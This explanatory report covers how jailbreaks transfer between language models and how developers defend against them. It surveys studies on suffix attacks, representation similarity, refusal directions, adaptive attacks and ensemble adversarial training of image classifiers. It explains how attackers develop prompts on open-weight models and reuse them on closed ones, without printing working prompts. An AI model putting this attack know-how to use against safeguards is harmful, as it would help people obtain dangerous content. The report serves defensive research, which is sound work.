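# Defending language models against adversarial prompts that work on many models: cross-model hardening and single-model safety tuning

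## What reusable adversarial prompts are and the two ways to defend against them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. At that point, it will continue a request for weapon-making instructions much as it would a request for a soup recipe. A later stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant and includes *safety training*, which is meant to stop it from producing dangerous or malicious content. Safety training usually consists of supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer gives the model example replies to imitate, and preference optimisation, in which the developer supplies better and worse replies and shifts the model towards the better ones (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*).

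Safety training aims to make a model respond to harmful requests with a *refusal*. A *false refusal* occurs when the model declines a harmless request, such as a chemistry student's homework question, or a filter blocks it. A defence that produces many false refusals is of little use, however safe it looks.

Companies rarely rely on refusals alone. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists monitoring as the other common safeguard. In monitoring, a second system checks the conversation and catches harmful output before the user sees it.

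An *adversarial prompt* is an input, written by a person or computed by a program, that is meant to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. A *jailbreak* is an adversarial prompt that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, and the word also refers to a technique for making such prompts. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many hand-written jailbreaks to two weaknesses. The first is that safety training can conflict with something else the model has learned, such as following the user's instructions. The second is that a request can arrive in a form that the model can read but that safety training never covered, such as a rare language.

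By December 2025 AISI had found a jailbreak that worked across a range of malicious requests in every system it had tested, but the effort required varied. On one leading system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On another, released within six months of the first, the job took more than seven hours and a new technique. Reuse matters because seven hours of work is a real obstacle if it produces one answer from one model, but much less of one if the same text then works for every request, or on every company's model.

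### Reuse across requests and reuse across models

An attack is universal if it works on a range of different requests, and transferable if it works on models other than the one it was found on. NIST lists these as separate properties, and an attack may have both.

A *universal jailbreak* works on most of the harmful requests in some domain, such as biology or hacking. Each study sets its own threshold for "most"; *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) requires more than 75%. A universal jailbreak need not work on other models, since AISI defines the term "for a given model". Developers also care whether a jailbreak is universal. When the US government raised a possible weakness in Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, Anthropic answered that the evidence concerned a narrow, non-universal jailbreak.

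An adversarial prompt *transfers* when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was made for. The attacker develops the prompt against the *source model* and then tries it on the *target model*.

This invented example shows the difference between the two properties. An attacker makes two prompts against model A, then tries each one with three harmful requests on models A, B and C.

| Prompt and request | Model A (source) | Model B | Model C |
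|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, request 1 | answers | refuses | refuses |
| Prompt 1, request 2 | answers | refuses | refuses |
| Prompt 1, request 3 | answers | refuses | refuses |
| Prompt 2, request 1 | answers | answers | answers |
| Prompt 2, request 2 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Prompt 2, request 3 | refuses | refuses | refuses |

Prompt 1 is universal on model A but fails on the other two models. Prompt 2 transfers to both other models but unlocks only request 1. Each prompt succeeds in three of the nine cells, so they would look identical in an average over the whole table. They need different repairs, because prompt 1 is a problem for the maker of model A, while prompt 2 points to something all three makers have missed about request 1.

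Reusable adversarial prompts became widely known in 2023, when Zou and colleagues published suffixes (strings that an attacker adds to the end of a request) that they had made against open-weight models. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour, anybody can download. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same suffixes also worked on commercial models whose insides the researchers could not see. An attacker can therefore develop a prompt in private on an open-weight model and then use it on a closed one.

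It is less clear how much attackers depend on transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) calls transfer a major vulnerability because nobody had a method for making universal jailbreaks against large frontier models without access to their internals. That reason no longer holds, since Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for two companies' flagship models through ordinary paid access in July 2026. Angell and colleagues also call transfer highly inconsistent, especially against heavily safety-tuned models, and link it partly to how similarly two models represent the same text.

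### Measuring success and transfer

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. In the table, prompt 1 has a rate of 100% on model A and 0% on model B, and prompt 2 has a rate of 33% on each model. Real measurements need two more ingredients, a judge and a number of attempts. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model; it gives a reply 1 if it counts as a success and 0 if it does not. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version of the rate, in slightly fuller notation, as

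$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{for some attempt } t \le K:\ J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

where $q_i$ is one of $n$ requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's reply on attempt $t$, $J$ is the judge and $K$ is the number of attempts allowed. One success in $K$ attempts is enough for a request to count.

The number of attempts and the choice of judge can both greatly change the measured success rate. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. When $p$ is 1%, this chance rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for ninety, even though the attack is no better. The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages. It scored 96.0% under a judge that only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases, and 2.7%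 under a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was. Of the 50 replies they read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, and the phrase-matching judge had counted these as successes.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates can be compared if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and estimate them accurately. They liken a common mistake to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Similarly, a defence that withstands one attempt per request has not been shown to be better than one that fails at least once in a hundred attempts. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate should be reported with a count of false refusals.

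Transfer adds a second model to the definition. Cai and colleagues write it as a condition on both. For a prompt $p$, a source model $f_S$, a target model $f_T$ and a criterion $c$ that is true of a harmful reply, $p$ transfers if

$$c(f_S(p)) \ \text{and}\ c(f_T(p)).$$

This two-part condition is stricter than what some studies measure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, builds prompts on a source model and records how often they work on a target model. For several attacks, the average success rate was higher on the target than on the source, which can only happen if some prompts failed on the source but worked on the target. Those prompts raise the survey's transfer rate but don't meet the condition. Defenders should still worry about them, because an attacker can use them against the target.

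### Blocking a prompt and blocking its mechanism

A *static attack* is fixed in advance and ignores the target's responses, while an *adaptive attack* changes based on them. Timm and colleagues, who call adaptive attacks "dynamic", distinguish the two by whether the attack uses feedback from the target. An attack is static if a program rewrites a prompt once without seeing the target's reply, or if the attacker sends a scripted second message whatever the first reply was. It is adaptive if the program tries a prompt, reads the reply and tries again.

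Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than static ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures the gap for prompt injection, a related attack that hides hostile instructions in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the best static attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the gap was narrower, at 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences with the best static results let through up to half of the adaptive attacks. These results cover only small models and one kind of attack, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports the same pattern for jailbreaks as well, finding that none of the twelve defences examined was robust to strong adaptive attacks.

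Static testing can also make a patch look more effective than it is. Suppose a jailbreak that disguises requests with a simple cipher spreads on a forum. The developer blocks it, runs the forum's text again, and finds that the success rate has dropped to zero. This shows that the safeguards now stop that text, but the cipher may still work inside a different sentence. Timm and colleagues expect companies to patch the exact wording of prompts that circulate widely, so they take the underlying mechanism from public sources and write new prompts around it. Evidence that a patch works against the mechanism has to come from new prompts that use the same mechanism and weren't used to make the patch, and preferably also from an attacker who can respond to the patch.

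The same caution applies to transfer. A prompt transferred unchanged to a target model is a static attack there, even if the attacker spent days refining it against the source model. A target that resists every transferred prompt has therefore passed only a static test.

### Tuning one model or hardening several

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacks so that it responds to them correctly. The developer collects prompts that get past the safeguards, pairs each with the reply the model should have given, and trains on the pairs. *Single-model tuning* is safety training of one model using only attacks made against that model. Every attack in the training set is a demonstrated weakness of that model, and the developer needs nobody else's cooperation. But a search against a single model may keep returning to the few strategies that work on it, and *Defending against Adaptive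 Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* finds that adversarial training stays brittle when its examples cover too few strategies.

*Cross-model hardening* is any defence that uses attacks, tests, guards or reports drawn from more than one model. It takes four main forms:

- *Pooled adversarial training* is adversarial training on attacks collected from several source models.
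- A shared guard protects several models at once. A *guard* is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs, its outputs or both. Cai and colleagues note the trade-off between the positions: a guard that reads only the prompt is cheap but misses more, while a guard that also reads the reply must wait until the model has produced it.
- Common tests run the same attacks against several models. They repair nothing by themselves, but they show a developer which known attacks others already stop.
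- Shared reports pass news of a jailbreak from whoever found it to other developers who may have the same weakness.

The last form needs some agreement about what a report means. Anthropic says there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

A developer can use both cross-model hardening and single-model tuning, but it is unclear how much attacks on other models add. If prompts transfer often, attacks found by others give the developer early warning and training examples it did not have to find. If they transfer rarely, many pooled examples will describe weaknesses the model never had, and searching harder for attacks on the model itself might do more good. The gain could also come from the variety of the attacks rather than the number of models behind them, in which case a developer could get much of the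 benefit by attacking its own model in more ways. NIST warns that attackers can also defeat guards, and that guards may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

### Who is defending

The choice also depends on what the defender controls. A company with one model holds the weights and can retrain it at any time, but it has no second model of its own to attack. Anything cross-model has to come from outside: open-weight models on which it can generate attacks, public collections of jailbreaks, shared tests, and reports from competitors. Such a company would naturally start with single-model tuning and add the four cross-model forms to it.

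A company with several models, such as a large one, a cheap one and one for writing code, can do nearly all of its cross-model hardening in-house, without rivals' cooperation. When a tester finds a prompt that breaks one model, the company can try it on the others, add it to every model's training set and update the guard they share. But the models often share training data and methods too, so attacks found on them may be less varied than attacks found on other companies' models. And a prompt that gets past the shared guard can reach every model behind it.

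A customer using several companies' models, such as a bank that sends customer queries to one and programming work to another, usually cannot retrain any of them. It can put its own guard in front of all of them, run the same tests on each before choosing a supplier, report what it finds, and move work away from a model that does badly. If it hosts an open-weight model, it can tune that one, though AISI considers such models particularly hard to safeguard, and an attacker can practise on an identical copy. AISI has also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks work on some recent systems, while others take specialists many hours to break. If the bank's users can choose which model receives their request, an attacker can pick the weakest, so offering a strong model as well does little to protect the bank.

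## A study of 20 models: when an adversarial prompt carries over

If transfer follows a pattern, a developer can work out which other models share its model's weaknesses. Angell and colleagues looked for such a pattern in 20 open-weight models from three families (Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen), ranging from 500 million to 70 billion weights.

Every model received the same 10,329 inputs from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that applies 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests. Some strategies wrap the request in a role-play or a false appeal to authority, and others encode it with a cipher. Each model answered each input ten times, producing about two million replies in total. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and how helpful it was, so a refusal and a useless reply both score 0.

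### Strength and similarity

Angell and colleagues call a prompt's average score on a model its *strength*, and its best score its *success*. With scores $s_1$ to $s_{10}$,

$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j, \qquad \text{success} = \max(s_1,\dots,s_{10}).$$

A prompt that gets one perfect harmful answer and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so scoring only one reply per prompt would often give the wrong result.

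Similarity takes more work to define. As a model reads a prompt, it converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises that list at every layer. These lists are the model's internal *representations*. Two models' lists can differ in length and in what each position stands for, so comparing them number by number makes no sense. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts each model places close together. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model, took the list for the last piece of each prompt about four-fifths of the way through the layers, and linked every prompt to the 100 others with the nearest lists. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of links for models A and B, their similarity is

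$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|},$$

the number of links the models share divided by the number that appear in either.

In an invented example, each model links each of four prompts (a bread recipe, a soup recipe, a tax letter and a job application) to one other. Model A links the two recipes to each other, and the tax letter and job application to each other. Model B differs only in linking the job application to the bread recipe instead of the tax letter. Of the five distinct links, the models share three, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

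The prompts were harmless so that the measure would not pick up refusals. Angell and colleagues chose the layer four-fifths of the way through each model because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship may look somewhat stronger than it would on a new set of models. The measure also requires access to both models' internals, so a company cannot compute it for a competitor's closed model.

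### How well the two measures predict transfer

Angell and colleagues tested whether a prompt's strength on the source model could separate the prompts that work on a target from those that don't. They counted a prompt as working if at least one of its ten replies scored 0.5 or more. They measured the separation with AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. They calculated the AUROC in both directions for every pair of models and averaged the two values.

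Strength predicted transfer better when the two models were more alike. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so a developer cannot treat low similarity as protection. The paper shows this relationship in a scatter plot but gives no correlation coefficient. In a February talk on the work, Angell (2026) said similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer.

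The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But this is weak evidence, because only six of the 20 models are that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-weight versions of Llama.

Angell noted in the talk that models from the same family tend to be more similar, perhaps because the developer trained them on the same data or trained one to copy another. Either could cause both the similarity and the transfer, which also complicates the link between them. By the same reasoning, a model that a company fine-tunes from a public base probably inherits some of the base's weaknesses.

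A high AUROC also doesn't mean that many prompts transfer. Suppose only ten of the 10,329 inputs work on some target, and they are the ten strongest on the source. The AUROC is then a perfect 1, although only about 0.1% of the inputs work on the target. A defender can therefore use the study to decide which prompts to worry about first, but it is much less useful for estimating how many will get through.

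### Making two models more alike

To test whether similarity causes jailbreaks to carry over, Angell and colleagues changed how similar the models were. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests (*distillation*), and added the imitator's own refusals to the training data so that it would still refuse harmful requests. The data included none of the other model's responses to harmful requests. They did this for three pairs of models, each pair drawn from two families. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair with the largest gain, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. After this training, strong jailbreaks against the imitator worked better on the model it imitated, both for the fixed StrongREJECT prompts and for new attacks made against the imitator.

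That last fact suggests that a model's everyday answers carry some information about which jailbreaks will work on it. It is harder to say whether the added similarity caused the added transfer. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but the gains in transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. Imitation also changes a model in other ways, such as the phrasing of its replies. And the transfer score averages only over prompts that are strong against the imitator, so the set of prompts changes as the imitator does. Training a second copy on some third model's answers would help separate these explanations. The evidence comes from only three pairs and one training recipe.

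In the conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) make a stronger claim, that transfer is a consequence of aligned representations rather than a by-product of safety training. They also report that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers, and argue that natural language exploits what models share while ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. Part of that gap may instead arise because some target models cannot decode the ciphers. In the talk, Angell described a request with its vowels removed, which a model may misread so badly that its answer is harmless. If the judge requires a helpful answer, that model will look resistant to the cipher.

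### Suffixes that fail to carry over

The suffix attacks of 2023 led many people to think that transfer was routine. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested this on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They made suffixes with the original automated search, which looks for a string that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request, and ran most searches for up to 24 hours. To avoid crediting a suffix with answers the model would have given anyway, they measured how much it added to the attack success rate. For example, a model that answers 20% of harmful requests without the suffix and 30% with it scores 10 points.

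Six of the 13 models had been trained for safety with preference optimisation: two sizes of Gemma, two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of Starling. Suffixes made on the source models that had worked best in 2023 added close to nothing on any of the six. Some of the other seven were vulnerable, including Koala-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and the smaller Guanaco. Two other automated attacks gave similarly uneven results. Suffixes made directly against Llama2-13B-Chat added only 4 points on average even on that model, and suffixes did not transfer reliably between it and the 7-billion-weight version.

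Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 work with its original judge and settings, and got similar results on the models that both studies used. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from the choice of models. The 2023 work included no transfer results for Llama2-7B-Chat, and Meade and colleagues found no transfer to it.

The failed transfer between the two Llama 2 siblings is not a clear counterexample to the 20-model study, even though siblings ought to be similar. Angell and colleagues claim that *strong* jailbreaks carry over between similar models, and a suffix that adds 4 points on its own source model is not strong. The suffix study does undermine the idea that an attacker can rely on finding a strong jailbreak.

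Meade and colleagues also tested models whose safety training consisted only of supervised fine-tuning on example replies. Several of these refused plain harmful requests about as well as the preference-optimised models did, but suffixes broke them quickly. After 100 steps of the search, suffixes had raised the attack success rate by at least 40 points on the fine-tuned models and had not raised it on Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β. One of the fine-tuned models, trained on Llama2-7B-Chat's own replies, learned to refuse harmful requests but did not become resistant to suffixes. Suffixes that broke the fine-tuned models also worked on requests that were not used to create the suffixes, including requests on quite different subjects.

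Two of the study's results count against the idea that preference optimisation is what stops suffixes. OpenChat-3.5-7B had no preference optimisation for safety and still resisted transferred suffixes. In the one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-weight model on the same data, one by fine-tuning and one by preference optimisation, and suffixes broke both equally fast. They suspect that the model was too small, or that there was too little data, for preference optimisation to work properly. Several of the resistant models had also been through extensive attack testing by people, which could account for some of their resistance.

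These models are old and small by 2026 standards. Suffixes also matter less than they did, and Angell said in February that they don't work well against most current models. Meade and colleagues give good evidence that one kind of attack transferred unreliably, but not that persona-style prompts do the same.

### What a suffix does inside a model

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) investigated why some suffixes transfer better than others. On each of four small models, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

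Their main tool is the *refusal direction*. Average a model's representations of many harmful prompts, average its representations of many harmless ones, and subtract the second from the first. The result, $v$, points from "harmless" towards "harmful", and earlier research had found that adding it to a harmless prompt's representation makes a model refuse. If $a$ is the representation of a harmful request and $a'$ is the representation of the same request with a suffix attached, the *suffix push* is

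$$\Delta = \langle a, v\rangle - \langle a', v\rangle,$$

which measures how far the suffix has moved the request away from refusal.

The push was the best predictor of success in three of the four models. With the other features at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. On the fourth model, Vicuna, the best predictor was how strongly the request pointed towards refusal before anyone added a suffix. A suffix was only slightly more likely to carry over between two requests if they had similar meanings. When Ball and colleagues changed the search to favour a larger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.38% to at most 2.14%. The gain was small, but it suggests that the push is a cause of success and not just a sign of it.

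Most of this concerns transfer between requests on one model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes made on Llama, the harder model to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. Similarity between the models' representations cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. The 20-model study cannot explain it either, because it averaged the two directions together. A simpler explanation is that a suffix with enough push to break the more resistant model has more than enough for the weaker one. This fits the results but remains a guess, because Qwen's suffixes succeeded on Llama too rarely for statistical analysis to reveal any pattern.

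### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* approaches the question from the other side, by asking which attacks should *not* transfer. It begins with a proof about two simple networks. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$, a list of $H$ numbers, and outputs the weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second has the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel,

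$$(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x),$$

so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input does the same damage to both.

If an attacker adds $\delta$ directly to the representation, the first network's output moves by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. If $Q$ is a random rotation, the second output is as likely to move away from what the attacker wants as toward it. For the attack that does the most damage to the first network, the second output moves on average about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as far as the first. With $H = 4{,}096$, the width of the 8-billion-weight Llama models, that is roughly 1.2%.

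Experiments on trained networks mostly followed the proof. On ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, attacks on the pictures transferred, but attacks on the inner layers mostly did not. On eight language models, the researchers fed optimised numbers straight into the model instead of text. These attacks broke the model they were made for but almost always failed on others, except where two models' representations lined up closely. The same distinction could explain why others had failed to transfer jailbreak images between models that read both pictures and text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), a later version of the work, argues that text enters every model through a shared vocabulary, while each model converts pictures in its own way. Even text attacks transferred unevenly, and a single suffix's success rate on models it was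 not made for could range from 0 to 100%.

The 20-model study measures similarity by whether the same inputs are neighbours in both models' representations. Rotating a set of points leaves each point's neighbours unchanged, so two networks whose representations differ only by a rotation would have a similarity of 1. This resolves most of the apparent contradiction between the claim that shared representations cause transfer and the proof, in which two networks have different representations but share every input attack. If $Q$ also stretches the representation, neighbours can change and similarity can fall, while input attacks still transfer perfectly. This may be why some dissimilar pairs in the study had a high AUROC.

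### Would changing one model's refusals stop transfer?

Angell and colleagues argue that safeguards trained into a model's weights will remain vulnerable to attacks developed on an imitation of the model, that strengthening those safeguards cannot fix this, and that developers should put their effort into external classifiers. Their experiments don't test that argument. They compared models as released, and then trained source models to resemble targets. They did not retrain a target's refusals and check whether jailbreaks stopped carrying over, and they did not test an external classifier.

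A listener at Angell's talk pointed out that a Llama model's representations would be almost identical before and after refusal training, even though only the trained version refuses. Angell replied that similarity on harmless prompts is the weaker form of similarity, so finding a correlation with it makes the result stronger. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but it leaves open whether refusal training can block a jailbreak without changing the representations much.

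The suffix study offers some evidence that it can. Meade and colleagues made Saferpaca-7B by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-2-7B on ordinary instructions and a few hundred safety examples. Meta built Llama2-7B-Chat from the same base, with much more thorough safety training. Meade and colleagues tried suffixes from 21 different sources and kept the best result for each target. Suffixes transferred well to Saferpaca-7B but hardly at all to Llama2-7B-Chat. So models with the same base don't necessarily share a weakness, and Meta's training seems to have removed most of this one. But nobody measured how much that training changed the model's representations as well as its refusals, and the result covers only suffixes.

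Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, give another reason to think that work on one model can protect it against many jailbreaks. They extracted a direction in the model's representations from a single class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken jailbreaks of quite different classes. They also found that effective jailbreaks reduce how harmful a prompt appears in the model's representations. If many jailbreaks depend on one internal effect, a developer might block several of them by making its own model harder to move in that direction, without collecting examples from anyone else.

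The two positions are compatible. Similar representations may determine whether a prompt has the same internal effect on two models, and each model's safety training may determine whether that effect is large enough to get an answer. If so, single-model tuning could stop a prompt that transferred through shared representations, and the claim that stronger safeguards cannot help would be too strong. This is conjecture, but a developer could test it on an open-weight model. The developer would retrain only the refusals, measure the model's similarity to other models before and after, and then try strong jailbreaks from those models, including some that the retraining had not covered. Meade and colleagues came closest to this test with their two 1.3-billion-weight models, but suffixes jailbroke both, so there was no resistance to explain.

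## Training image classifiers on attacks made against other models

Researchers faced the choice between single-model and cross-model training with image classifiers in 2017, six years before the suffix attacks on language models. An *image classifier* assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker alters the pixels to make the classifier choose the wrong label, ideally without a person noticing the change. Experiments are easier with images than with language because every picture has a known right answer, so nobody needs a judge, and because a single number, the *budget* $\varepsilon$, caps how far the attacker may change each pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 allows a change of up to 16 levels either way.

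### The attack inside the training objective

Adversarial training of a classifier $h$ has a standard formula:

$$\min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(h(x'),y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label, and $x'$ is an altered copy in which no pixel value has changed by more than $\varepsilon$. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the alteration that maximizes the loss, and the developer adjusts the model to minimize the average of this worst-case loss.

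For a large network nobody can find the true maximum, so the developer puts an actual attack in its place. The cheapest is the one-step attack,

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h(x),y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. A one-step attack computes this gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes multi-step attacks, which update the picture repeatedly and clip the result to stay within the budget. They usually do more damage to the model they attack, but each step needs another gradient. This required a lot of computation on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs, and an early attempt at adversarial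 training on that scale used one-step attacks.

### How training on one-step attacks goes wrong

The attack depends on the model that the developer is training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training can therefore lower the loss in two ways. The model can become robust, or its gradients can change so that the one-step attack misses harmful alterations that still exist.

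Suppose a picture has one adjustable pixel. Brightening the pixel by 16 levels gives a loss of 3 and a wrong label, while darkening it by 16 gives a loss of 0.1 and the right label. At the original picture the gradient points towards brightening, so the attack brightens the pixel. Training is meant to reduce the resulting loss of 3, but it can instead change the loss slightly, and only near the original picture, so that the gradient there points towards darkening. The attack then darkens the pixel and the loss is 0.1, so the training figures look as good as if the model were robust, even though brightening the pixel still gives a wrong label.

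Tramèr and colleagues compared the ordinary Inception v3, a Google image classifier, with a version that an earlier team had trained on one-step attacks against the model itself. A one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach on the ordinary model, and about 7% on the adversarially trained version.

Direct one-step attacks, computed from the model's own weights, produced an error rate of 69.6% on the ordinary version and 26.6% on the trained one. One-step attacks made on a different, undefended classifier produced a higher error rate on the trained version, 36.3%, even though an attacker who holds the model's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient, enough to leave the region where the gradient is misleading, raised the trained version's error rate under direct attack to 64.8%.

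*Fast is better than free* (2020) later named such a collapse *catastrophic overfitting*. According to *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), accuracy under multi-step attack suddenly drops to nearly 0% while accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply. A developer who tracks only the one-step attack used in training would mistake this failure for a large improvement.

Misleading gradients can also arise without adversarial training. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) studies small classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. These classifiers resisted direct gradient attacks, but attacks transferred from conventionally trained classifiers cut their accuracy to 8.29%. Adding adversarial training raised their accuracy under transferred attacks to 30.88%.

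### Borrowing attacks from fixed models

Ensemble adversarial training computes some of its training attacks on other models, which are already trained and stay fixed. In the one-pixel example, another classifier's gradient still points towards brightening the pixel, however the model in training has distorted its own loss. The model then trains on the brightened picture and can lower its loss only by labelling that picture correctly. The method relies on transfer, because attacks computed on other models must also work against the model being trained.

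Tramèr and colleagues replaced half of the pictures in each training batch with altered ones, switching between alterations made using the model in training and alterations made using the fixed models. They then tested the trained model on attacks made using three classifiers that had not been used in training, with several one-step and multi-step methods. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16/256, and the last column shows the highest error rate from any transferred attack.

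| Classifier and training | No attack | Direct one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own attacks only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, own attacks and two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, own attacks and three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
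| Inception ResNet v2, own attacks only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, own attacks and two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

These error rates include pictures that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. With those subtracted, the worst transferred attack added about 29 percentage points of error to the ordinary Inception v3, 19 after training on its own attacks, and 10 after training on attacks made against other models as well. Adding the other models' attacks helped substantially against attackers without the model's weights. It helped little against attackers with the weights, where direct multi-step attacks, and one-step attacks with the random start, worked about as well as before.

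In the table, adding a third fixed model lowered the transferred error by only 0.6 points. It also raised the direct one-step error from 30.0% to 43.3%, because the model being trained now trained on fewer attacks generated from itself. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that using a variety of models helps a little, and that the main benefit comes from generating attacks on models other than the one being trained.

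Their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are mostly consistent with this. Training on attacks made against a single fixed model of the same design as the one being trained cut the highest error rate on transferred attacks from 10.8% to 6.6% for one design and from 29.3% to 17.2% for another. For a third design, it raised the error rate from 32.5% to 38.6%, and using three fixed models lowered it to 29.8%. So a developer could often, but not always, get most of the benefit from a second model of its own.

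Training on other models' attacks took moderately more passes through the training pictures. Inception v3 needed 280, compared with 187 when it trained on its own attacks, partly because Tramèr and colleagues used smaller batches to fit all the models in memory. The larger Inception ResNet v2 needed 175, compared with about 160 for a baseline. A developer can compute the fixed models' gradients in advance, so each batch takes less computation than in standard adversarial training. The resulting models were slightly less accurate on unaltered pictures, by 0.4 to 2.2 points, than models trained on their own attacks.

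### What stronger attacks did to the result

Tramèr and colleagues also proved a bound on the loss $R(\mathcal{A}^*)$ under a future attack $\mathcal{A}^*$. In simplified form, it holds with high probability that

$$R(\mathcal{A}^*)\ \le\ \hat{R}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}) + \text{disc}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}},\mathcal{A}^*) + c_N.$$

The first term on the right is the average loss on the training attacks, and $c_N$ shrinks as the number of training examples $N$ grows. The middle term, the *discrepancy*, measures how differently the new attack and the training attacks affect models. Roughly speaking, it is small if models that do well against the training attacks also do well against the new one. The proof does not guarantee that it is small, and the attacker chooses the new attack.

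The defence worked well at first. The Inception ResNet v2 model placed first of 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on deliberately easy pictures. Another team's defence won the final round with the same average accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% on some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, was built on Tramèr and colleagues' model.

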